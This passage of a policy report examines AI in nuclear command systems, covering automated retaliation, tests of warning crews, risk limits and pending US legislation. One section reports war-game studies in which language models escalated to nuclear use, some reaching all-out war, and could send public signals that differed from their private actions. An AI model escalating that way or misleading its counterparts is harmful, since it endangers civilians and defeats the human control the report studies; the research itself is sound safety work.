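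In one respect this is more cautious than launch on warning, since a false radar track cannot trigger it without an explosion. But the two main conditions are not independent, because an accidental nuclear explosion near a command centre could both set off the sensors and cut the link to the leaders. This common-cause error would make an accident look like a successful attack. The officer would then have to judge the situation with almost no information and nobody to ask, so having a human in the loop would hardly amount to meaningful human control.

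Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs a similar system because newer weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, leave a president too little time to respond. Depp and Scharre answer that the United States should strengthen the forces that can survive an attack and explicitly promise never to build a dead hand. Surviving submarines and communications would also let the president wait, without handing the decision to a machine or a lone officer. The case for automation is stronger for a country with a small arsenal and a fragile command system, but such a country is also likely to have less reliable sensors.

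A leader might also automate retaliation to frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). They reasoned that a nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. That risk would not stop a computer, so giving it the decision might make the threat more convincing.

Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, he keeps the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is switched on.

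In the first experiment, 800 British adults each read one of the two versions, chosen at random. The second experiment repeated this with about 1,060 people but left out a sentence that stressed the computer's final say. In the third, 117 members of the British Parliament read both versions in random order.

| Outcome, automated compared with human-controlled threat | First public study | Second public study | Members of Parliament |
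|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference; about 39% for both |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The politicians did not think an automated launch was more likely, but they were less willing to risk one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates, or found it easier to justify backing down when facing an unprecedented machine. Neither explanation has been tested. The experiment also assumed that everyone knew the system was on, whereas a real government would have to consider whether Putin was bluffing. In the first study, 42 to 47 per cent of the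 public still supported defying him.

The results are too mixed to show that automated threats would work, but they give a leader some reason to try. A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), contrasts Perimeter's defensive purpose with this offensive use. Outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart, because a system that gives a frightened leader more time could use the same sensors, computers and missiles as one built for blackmail. The difference is in what triggers them. Perimeter requires a nuclear explosion and a silent leadership, while the system in the experiment would launch as soon as its software indicated that NATO aircraft were on their way, leaving nobody time to check.

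## Testing whether the human check works under pressure

Separate data, options written in advance and a rule for disagreement all depend on tired, frightened people following a procedure within minutes. To find out whether they do, a command has to test people with both true and false warnings and record how they respond.

### What a test has to show

A test must show that people reject false warnings and accept true ones within the decision window. It needs both kinds of warning, because a crew that called every warning false would catch all the false ones but miss a real attack. It also needs the real time limit, because a crew that can judge every case correctly in an hour may not be able to do so in four minutes.

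Accepting a true warning means reporting that missiles are on their way, not launching. A president can believe a warning and still wait for the attack to land, so a test that records only whether a player launched does not separate the player's judgment about the facts from their choice about policy. Most of the public studies have this problem, and none of those below measures all three results.

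### Playing the president in virtual reality

The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the arms control researcher Moritz Kütt built The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation named after the president's code card. They collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Each participant takes the oath as president, learns of an incoming nuclear strike, and has minutes to respond before the strike destroys the US land-based missiles. Advisers offer three options. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the launch codes, so participants never see what follows.

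In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a 2021 newspaper article reposted by the research society ISPR, Kütt says that most people chose an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, the legal scholar Riles says that two-thirds launch, even when advisers warn of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. The two accounts may describe different groups of participants or use different ways of counting. Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of play and interviews in a public archive, with release set for December 2025 (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025). Other researchers may be able to use them to settle this.

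In a lecture reported by Princeton SGS (2025), Weiner concluded that emotion and intuition dominate such decisions and that leaders may form their preferences on the spot. The launch rates fit that view, but they don't measure how well people check a warning, since players may simply differ on how sure a president must be before launching. The reported results also include no comparison of true and false warnings, so they cannot show whether anyone could tell them apart.

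Related survey experiments tested how the list of options affects the decision. Weiner asked one group to choose among strikes with different death tolls and gave another group the same strikes plus an explicit choice not to launch. More people declined to launch when they saw that choice, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths chose not to launch. Weiner infers that they had never wanted to launch but had not thought to ask for that option.

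Adding a worse strike to the options can have the opposite effect. The psychologist Paul Slovic, the former nuclear strike adviser Daniel Post and three colleagues asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. When the choices were no strike, a bomb that killed 100,000 civilians and a bomb that killed two million, more people chose the smaller bomb than when it was the only strike available. This is called the "decoy effect", and shops use it to sell large popcorn. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) warns that biases familiar from consumer choices may also affect military and civilian leaders.

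These results support the earlier proposal to include waiting in every list of options. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. The results also mean that a test has to use the command's actual briefing materials, because a president who would choose to wait if that option were listed may launch if it is missing.

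### War games about vulnerable command systems

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied group decisions with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear state whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a disputed region. In a second, more intense crisis, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly told each team one of four things: that it had a cyber weapon that could probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch, that the neighbour had such a weapon against it, that both sides did, or that neither did.

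| What the team believed | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Only we can disable the other side's NC3 | 41% | 21% |
| Each side can disable the other's | 38% | 11% |
| Only they can disable ours | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side can | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and 9 per cent did in the second. Teams that feared for their own command system were, if anything, more cautious. The danger came from confidence, as players tended to trust their own cyber weapon and play down the threat from the enemy's, even though the researchers had described both in almost the same hedged language. In the second crisis, over 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway.

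More importantly for human checks, fear led many teams to hand launch authority to junior commanders or to machines to protect their ability to retaliate. One team told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command system, even if no nuclear weapon had exploded. These teams removed a check that everyone had assumed would stay in place. A command should therefore test both whether people perform a check properly and whether they keep it when dropping it looks safer.

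There are reasons for caution about the percentages. Each group had fewer than about 30 teams, so 21 per cent is only about half a dozen. Schneider and her colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapons more powerful than real ones are likely to be, and the players had about three hours for both crises. More than half the players had at least 15 years' professional experience, but only 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts. One player reported that the team had "overruled and impeached" its leader for wanting to use nuclear weapons, which American advisers have no power to do to a president.

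The game was also about cyberattacks, not AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes randomised games from early 2023 that did involve AI, with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. A rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, but a warning centre needs to know how its own software affects its officers. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for more experimental games on how AI influences people who make hard decisions.

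A separate series of war games, Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, comes closer because it varied the structure of the early-warning network. In a later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Schneider argues that the most dangerous cyberattacks exploit people's trust in their data. On that view, only switching the software off is too easy a test, and testers should also include software that keeps running and gives convincing wrong answers.

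### Language models as players and advisers

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested in military war games escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Developers have since replaced those models several times.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear leaders in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither side could see the other's choice for that turn. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

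| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column needs explaining because the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with something more extreme, to imitate accidents. Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to this feature, although the model had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model made any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

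Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios might explain some of the difference. Even so, a command that tests an AI adviser only on problems without a deadline could badly misjudge how it will behave when time is short.

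Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested single recommendations instead of whole games. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and expanded them into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Three models recommended these options more often when the prompt mentioned a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

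A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An officer who asks once cannot know whether asking again would change the recommendation. Asking twice is an easy way to expose an unstable answer, though two matching answers would not be independent confirmation.

Neither study shows what a human would do with the advice. Payne's models had no human supervisors and were trying to win, and Jensen and colleagues required a choice from a fixed list with no correct answer. The models' high rates of nuclear use are also not comparable to the 9 per cent rate among human teams, because the models played many turns against an opponent that fought back and the human teams did not.

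### How far role-play applies to real leaders

A student in a headset risks nothing, has no years of briefings to draw on, and may launch partly to see what happens, whereas a real president would know that the order could kill millions. The enthusiasm of officials who tried The Nuclear Biscuit is weak evidence that it predicts what a president would do. A former arms control negotiator said that people "come out a changed person", which suggests only that the experience is vivid. The project's partners include Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, so a sceptic could reasonably want someone else to repeat the study.

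The wider research has similar weaknesses. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 256 articles published since the Cold War and found only some progress beyond scattered, one-off studies. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on what makes one war game better than another.

Post replies that presidents have the same suggestible brains as everyone else. That is a good reason to expect the same biases in the White House, but comparisons within an experiment are more likely to apply to leaders than the raw rates are. If similar people launch less often when the page lists "don't launch" as an option, the wording caused the difference, and a president may well react in the same direction. The share of students who launch is a poor estimate of the chance that a president would.

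The gap is much smaller for warning crews, although fear is still missing. An officer in a simulator uses the same screens, follows the same checklist and talks to the same colleagues as on a normal shift, and many real alarms look like drills at first. A command can therefore measure its crews' performance fairly directly, while exercises with senior officials are better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often they occur.

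Language models are poor substitutes for leaders in simulations. Payne writes that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. The simulations do provide direct evidence about the models, which matters if a command plans to use a model as an adviser.

### Fail-safe reviews

Crew tests do not reveal faults in places nobody thought to test. A fail-safe review is a periodic independent examination of how nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The reviewers come from outside the responsible commands and need access to secret systems and records. They trace each route to unintended use, look for safeguards along it, and advise the government on repairs.

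Congress ordered such a review in the US defence act for fiscal year 2022. It covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, nuclear command and control, and the systems that detect and assess an attack. That scope includes AI in a warning centre but does not clearly include the conventional tools that worry Shanahan.

*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, which Isabelle Williams wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, calls for every country with nuclear weapons to hold reviews that take account of AI. Williams wants governments to learn where AI is used across the nuclear enterprise, including in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. She also warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, or that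 engineers can adequately test the technology.

Reviewers can turn each of those assumptions into a task. They can feed faults into the software and repeat the exercise after every major update. They can measure how often officers reject the software's wrong answers, whereas in an older review they might have checked only that the procedure included an officer. They can also require developers to state which failures their tests could have detected and how rare a failure would have to be for the tests to miss it.

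### Setting a tolerable level of risk

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose judging the whole system by its chance of causing an accidental launch. They think promises to keep a human in the loop create a false sense of security.

Saltini and Pan take the regulation of nuclear power stations as their model. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation, and it allows designers some freedom in how they meet safety goals. The Commission illustrates this approach with a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically. For nuclear weapons, Saltini and Pan give the example of keeping the risk of accidental launch below one in ten million per year.

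Engineers estimate such a risk by drawing an event tree. They start with a fault, list the safeguards that could stop it, and multiply the chances that each one fails. The fault could be, for example, AI software falsely reporting an attack.

| Event | Chance | Yearly chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Software reports a false attack | Once in 10 years | 1 in 10 |
| Backup system fails to correct it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
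| Crew fails to catch it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| President orders a launch because of it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |

This system would exceed the proposed limit by a factor of ten, even though it has a human in the loop at two points. The method lowers the estimated risk only for errors that people stop. If the crew approved everything, its chance of failing to stop an error would be 1, and its review would not reduce the risk.

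Each figure has to describe what happens after the earlier safeguards have failed. If the crew's display uses the same data as the backup system, an error that gets past the backup will usually get past the crew too. If the crew missed eight in ten of these errors instead of one in ten, the yearly risk would rise to 1 in 125,000. An analyst who overlooked this common cause would understate the risk eightfold.

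The true figures are much harder to find. If a check fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent with no failures at 95 per cent confidence, which is roughly 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, a command can say only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 per cent.

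| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |

For the overall limit, each "trial" is a year of operation, so proving it directly would take 30 million years. By the same calculation, the eight decades since 1945 without an accidental nuclear launch show only that the risk has probably been below about 4 per cent a year. An event tree avoids part of this problem because a command can test the crew's one-in-ten figure with a few dozen trials, but the command then has to trust that the tree includes every important route to a launch.

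Saltini and Pan acknowledge most of these difficulties. They say the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, and they would keep layers of separate safeguards alongside it. They also accept that governments may be unable to measure the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think either result would be useful because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

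A numerical limit is most convincing when it is used to reject bad designs. If crew tests alone put the estimate above the limit, the design fails, however uncertain the rest of the estimate is. An estimate below the limit is much weaker evidence that a design is acceptable, because one overlooked route to failure or one shared fault could make it wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### A specimen test plan

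The following plan would test warning crews who use AI. The numbers are illustrative, and a command would have to adapt them to its own equipment and staff.

Sixty crews work in a simulator with no connection to the live network, since test data in a live computer caused the false alarm of November 1979. Crews know they are in a simulator but not what will happen. Testers put the cases in random order and add long quiet periods, because officers who expect an attack every twenty minutes will behave differently from officers on an ordinary night. Each crew has four minutes from the first alert, and a later answer counts as a failure even if it is correct. The limit includes the three minutes Blair allows for a first assessment and one minute for comparing the AI's report with separate data.

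| Case | What the testers do | What the crew should do | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| False warning | The AI reports twelve missiles, but working direct sensors show none | Report the contradiction and mark the warning as unconfirmed | 300 |
| True warning | The AI and the direct sensors show the same attack | Report an attack and say which sensors support it | 300 |
| AI outage | The AI freezes after its first alert | Give a count from the direct sensors | 100 |
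| Misled second officer | A faked call tells the second officer that another command post has confirmed a false attack | Trace the claim, or send up both officers' judgments with the reason they differ | 100 |
| Broken direct sensor | The AI is right, and one direct display has failed | Find the broken sensor and report the attack | 100 |

The broken-sensor case is meant to catch crews who have learned that the AI is always wrong in tests. At 20 minutes a trial, including simulator resets, the plan needs about 300 hours, or five hours per crew. Spreading the trials across crews matters because 300 trials with one excellent crew would show only how well that crew performs.

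The command should fix the pass marks before testing starts:

- **False warnings:** the check fails if any crew reports a planted false attack as confirmed. A clean set of 300 would put the failure rate below about 1 per cent.
- **True warnings:** the check fails if any crew does not pass on a real attack, or if crews wrongly label more than eight of the 300 as false. Eight or fewer would put the rate of wrong labels below 5 per cent.
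- **The three smaller sets:** any failure counts. A clean set of 100 would put the failure rate for that case below about 3 per cent.
- **Skipped checks:** a correct answer counts as a failure if the screen logs show that nobody opened the separate data. The crew may simply have guessed well.

After a failure, the command has to find the cause, change the equipment, procedure or training, and run a new set of tests. Repeating the same test and reporting only the successful run would make the percentages meaningless. A major software update should also require a new test.

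Other crews should work through the same true and false warnings without AI, which would take another 200 hours. Saltini and Pan suggest, as a basic goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. If crews with AI accept more false warnings than crews without it, the system does not meet that goal, even if it makes crews faster.

Senior officials cannot spend hundreds of hours in a simulator, so testers will have to rely on a few exercises with the people who would brief the president. Testers could give these officials an AI-written list of options that leaves out waiting, hide that nobody has checked the number of missiles, or offer to save two minutes by letting the software skip the crew's review. The human check fails if the officials read out the list unchanged, present the number as confirmed, or accept the offer.

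## Making the rules binding and showing that they are kept

A command whose crews fail these tests can still put its software into service unless an enforceable rule forbids it. A legislature can write that rule for its own military and tie funding or penalties to it. Rival governments have no such authority over each other, and they can't look inside each other's command systems to see who decides.

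### From a pledge to a law

A statute would bind both the president and the Pentagon until Congress changed it. A president can withdraw a pledge at any time, and the Pentagon can rewrite a directive, which is an internal order to its staff. Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Small Wars Journal, President Trump told the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid use of AI and to update this directive within 90 days.

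Statutes also differ in strength. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 is a statement of policy that officials are supposed to follow, but it sets no penalty and no money depends on it. A ban on spending has more force because the US government may spend only what Congress has provided. Officials who knowingly break such a ban can lose their jobs and, under the Antideficiency Act, go to prison. Auditors also find it easier to trace a payment than to judge whether an officer really exercised control.

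In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three House members from both parties proposed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence bill. It would have denied federal funds for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system "not subject to meaningful human control", as quoted in techyes' *Ai nuclear weapon launch ban bill markey lieu beyer buck*. Congress did not pass it. A weakness of the quoted ban is that it applies to money for the launch itself, when no auditor could object. A ban on buying or connecting such a system would take effect years earlier, while an official could still refuse to sign the contract.

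Congress also chooses how long a rule lasts. For years it renewed a requirement for at least 400 land-based missiles in each annual defence act. According to the Federation of American Scientists article *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, it then moved the rule into Title 10, the permanent law on the armed forces, so that only a new law can undo it.

Binding law can also reduce the time leaders have to decide. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) of this year's Senate defence bill describes a section that would reinforce an existing ban on lowering the alert level of those missiles. A president who wanted to lower it would first need Congress to change the law. The ban does not stop a president from choosing to wait during an attack.

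### The defence bill for 2027

The annual defence act is one of the few bills that Congress treats as certain to pass, so members attach AI rules to it. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in last year's act.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", and calls this ban categorical. But Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) summarises the text as banning nuclear launch or lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". If that phrase also applied to nuclear launch, the ban would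 have a large exception, so it matters where the phrase appears in the final act.

Even under a categorical ban, the earlier example of twelve reported missiles would still be legal. Software could discard readings and draft the strike options, as long as the president chose one. The committee also left out a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier.

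The rest of the committee's framework could do more for human control. It would require that operators can supervise a system, stop it and see adequate monitoring data. A central record would list failures and near misses, and the Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work against an adversary who adapts. But the administration has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, so it might lack the staff to do this.

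It is also unclear whether these rules would cover a missile-warning filter. The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), which summarises the bill behind the committee's text, describes a framework for "AI-enabled autonomous weapon systems", and a filter is not a weapon. Under the same bill, operators would keep a manual override until the AI is about as reliable as a crewed system. That may be sensible for a drone with thousands of recorded flights, but nobody can run enough trials to show the same reliability for nuclear warning, so the override for nuclear warning should have no end date.

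A Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed 50 to 46 in July, short of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)). By October the full House had passed its own bill, while the Senate had only its committee's text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026)). The House committee's draft had only told the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind. In early December Congress had still not enacted a final version, so the ban on AI launch decisions remained a proposal.

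### Certificates, contracts and withheld money

Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, is the most detailed attempt to document human control in a form that can be audited. It would ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets or carry out a nuclear launch. Other "high-consequence" uses would need written approval from an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. That official would first have to ensure that the Pentagon had tested the system under realistic conditions, recorded its known failure modes, trained its users and prepared a fallback.

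Under the bill, the Pentagon would normally notify the two armed services committees 15 days before first use. The notice would summarise the tests and identify the people accountable. Those people would need training, access to the basis for important outputs where technically feasible, and the "authority and practical ability" to stop the system. This comes close to meaningful human control, though the bill sets no minimum time for them to think.

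The bill is weaker on warning systems. Its definition of a high-consequence use mentions NC3, but the list of uses that the defence secretary must designate does not name missile warning. A secretary could therefore choose not to designate a warning filter, and nobody would have to certify it. Adding "detection and assessment of a nuclear attack" to the list would close the gap.

The bill would also put reporting duties into contracts. An AI company would have 72 hours to report a theft of its model or tampering with its training data, and seven days to report a serious new vulnerability or worrying behaviour. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress. A warning crew would have no means of finding a fault in a language model that analysts use every day, but these reports could expose it. Because a crisis can be over in 72 hours, commands would also need an immediate notice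 to stop relying on a suspect model.

Contracts can weaken safeguards too. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what Liang describes as unprecedented coercive action against the company. A check on nuclear use should therefore not depend on limits set by a supplier. However, the "lawful use" clause gives Congress more reach, because once a statute forbids a use, every contract with the clause excludes that use.

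Congress can enforce its demands for reports by withholding fairly small sums. The Senate bill would hold back 15 per cent of the Air Force secretary's travel money until the service delivers a strategy for maintaining its Minuteman missiles. A similar clause could hold back money for new warning software until an independent office reports that crews using it have passed tests with both true and false warnings. Withholding the software money would give the Pentagon a stronger reason to comply than cutting travel does, but the delay would be risky if the software was due to replace failing equipment.

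| Instrument | Example | Who can undo it | If officials ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge or directive | Directive 3000.09 | President or defence secretary | Internal discipline at most |
| Statement of policy in law | Section 1638 | Congress | Criticism, but no set penalty |
| Ban on spending | Block Nuclear Launch bill | Congress | Possible dismissal or prosecution |
| Direct prohibition | Senate committee's ban on AI launch decisions | Congress | The act is unlawful, and "lawful use" contracts exclude it |
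| Certificate and notice | Gillibrand's bill | Congress | A named official has to answer for it |
| Withheld money | Senate bill's travel cut | Congress, or the department by complying | The money stays blocked |

### What a foreign inspector could not confirm

Members of the armed services committees can demand briefings on classified systems, but a foreign government has to rely on what it can see, which has worked fairly well for counting weapons. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposes a freeze on strategic missile launchers and bombers at current numbers, which are fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia and about 550 for China. In a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) argues that countries could check such a freeze remotely. But a satellite photograph of a silo can't show whether a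 person or a program decided to launch the missile.

An inspector inside the command post would learn little about whether the rules are kept. She could watch an officer study a screen and press a button, but the same computer might have an automatic mode that was switched off during her visit. Engineers could also change the software soon after she left. To rule this out, she would need the code, the training data and a map of every connection. No nuclear-armed state is likely to hand these over, because an enemy could use them to plan a cyberattack.

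Cryptography could help a little. A government could give an inspector a digital fingerprint of its software, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code. On a later visit, she could confirm without reading the code that the program was the same. She still would not know what the program does, or whether another one runs in a different building.

Physical separation is easier to check than behaviour. Kimball wants early-warning AI to stay physically disconnected from launch authority, as one of several "firebreaks" that would block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. A domestic inspector can confirm that no cable links the two, and a software update cannot restore the connection. This separation would prevent an automatic launch, but an officer could still read a false warning to the president over the telephone.

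### What governments could exchange instead

Perry World House (2026), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has started a project to find AI and nuclear measures that both Washington and Beijing might accept. It doubts that Cold War-style treaties can work among three major nuclear powers, but thinks that worry about AI has created an opening. It notes that governments have readily disavowed machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing them. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

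**Declaring AI uses and forbidding some of them** would be the most direct substitute for inspection. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to tell a standing group of government experts regularly which AI tools their nuclear command systems use and how they limit the risks. He would forbid using AI to help select nuclear targets, both in war plans and during a war. Outsiders could compare each report with budgets, contracts and official testimony. For example, the head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, so a US report that listed no AI would not be credible. Russia and China publish far less, so the same duty would expose the United States more, and American officials could reasonably object to that.

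Reports are of little use if each country means something different by NC3. **Shared definitions** would take little effort, and researchers at the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have worked on a joint glossary of AI terms in unofficial talks. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the specific attributes of AI systems that they find destabilising. Two candidates would be discarding sensor readings before a person sees them and updating software while it is in service. Officers could recognise either attribute in their own systems more easily than they could recognise "human control".

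Governments might learn more about how seriously a rival takes the problem by exchanging testing practices. Perry World House points out that because much of the technology is commercial, its standards and tests are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing a secret programme. But public tests of commercial models do not cover missile warning. For those tests, governments could share the method and keep the results secret. One could tell another that it tests crews on true and false warnings and repeats the tests after every major update, without revealing which decoys fooled the crews.

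**Incident notification** gives a rival a message it can partly check. In June 1980 a faulty chip led American bomber crews to start their engines. If that happened today, China might see the activity by satellite. If the United States quickly reported a false alarm, China could check whether the crews then stood down. A government could also send such a message to cover real preparations, so the recipient should keep watching to test the claim.

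In joint exercises, officials from both countries could work through an invented incident and practise using the channel without either side having to show its real systems. The exercise would measure how long a message takes to reach someone who can act on it, but it could not show how a national warning crew would behave in private.

Perry World House thinks critics exaggerate when they say AI changes too fast for agreements. It argues that militaries absorb technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that remain unsettled for years. That is plausible for equipment inside NC3, much of which is old. It is less convincing for conventional intelligence tools, which commanders used on a large scale in Iran and can replace much faster.

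### Whether an unverified promise is worth anything

Sceptics argue that a promise nobody can verify restrains only honest governments. Suppose two rivals agree to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. One keeps its word, while the other secretly uses software to find mobile launchers faster and gains a military advantage. The honest state might also relax, cut spending on its own safeguards and learn of the cheating only during a war. Unable to detect cheating, it could neither punish the cheater nor respond in time.

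The usual reply is that leaders have their own reasons to stay in control. A president who secretly let a program launch missiles would give up the most important power of the office and risk dying because of a software fault. The country would gain nothing that well-protected submarines could not provide. A promise to keep a person in charge of launches would therefore hold even if each government privately expected the other to cheat.

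Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin set a precedent for such a promise in January 1994, when they agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries. Neither government could inspect the other's guidance computers, and crews could reload the old targets within minutes. The agreement did almost nothing to prevent a deliberate attack, but it made an accidental launch less likely to hit a city, and each side lost very little by keeping it.

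The argument from self-interest is weakest for a leader who expects to die in the first strike. Soviet leaders built Perimeter for that reason, and the war-game teams that feared for their command systems handed launch authority to junior officers or machines. A leader who wants to frighten an opponent might even announce that launch would be automatic. Self-interest also does little to keep AI out of warning and targeting, where greater speed may bring an advantage.

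For each proposed commitment, a government can ask whether it would still want to keep the commitment after learning that its rival had broken it. If so, verification is useful but not essential.

| Promise | Would a state keep it if its rival cheated? | What the rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides on any launch | Yes, unless its leaders fear they could not survive an attack | Almost nothing |
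| Warning AI has no connection to launch systems | Yes | Perhaps one site, never all of them |
| No AI in nuclear targeting | Probably not, if speed brings an advantage | Leaks, contracts and intelligence |
| Warning software is tested with true and false alarms | Yes | The method, but not the results |
| Prompt notice of AI incidents | Mostly, since it lowers the risk of a mistaken attack | Whether visible forces match the message |

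Of the promises in the table, only the targeting ban really depends on verification, and it is among the hardest to verify. Congress could still impose such a ban on US forces, as Gillibrand proposes, if members judged errors in AI-selected targets more dangerous than a loss of speed. For the other promises, no government should remove its own safeguards because a rival has signed.

### The US–China channel

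Larger forums have produced little on this subject. The 2026 NPT review conference ended without an agreed outcome, and Kimball reports that the published version of a US-led declaration on military AI omitted the nuclear passage in the 2023 draft. Su and colleagues suggest exchanging views at the summits on military AI and in the working groups of an existing disarmament initiative, but the United States and China declined to join the most recent summit's declaration. Talks between the two governments are therefore more promising for now.

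At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) cites the White House's account of a dialogue channel on the risks and benefits of AI, with a further exchange due in November. These descriptions suggest two different functions, since diplomats can hold a dialogue at scheduled meetings, but an incident channel needs staff on duty at all hours.

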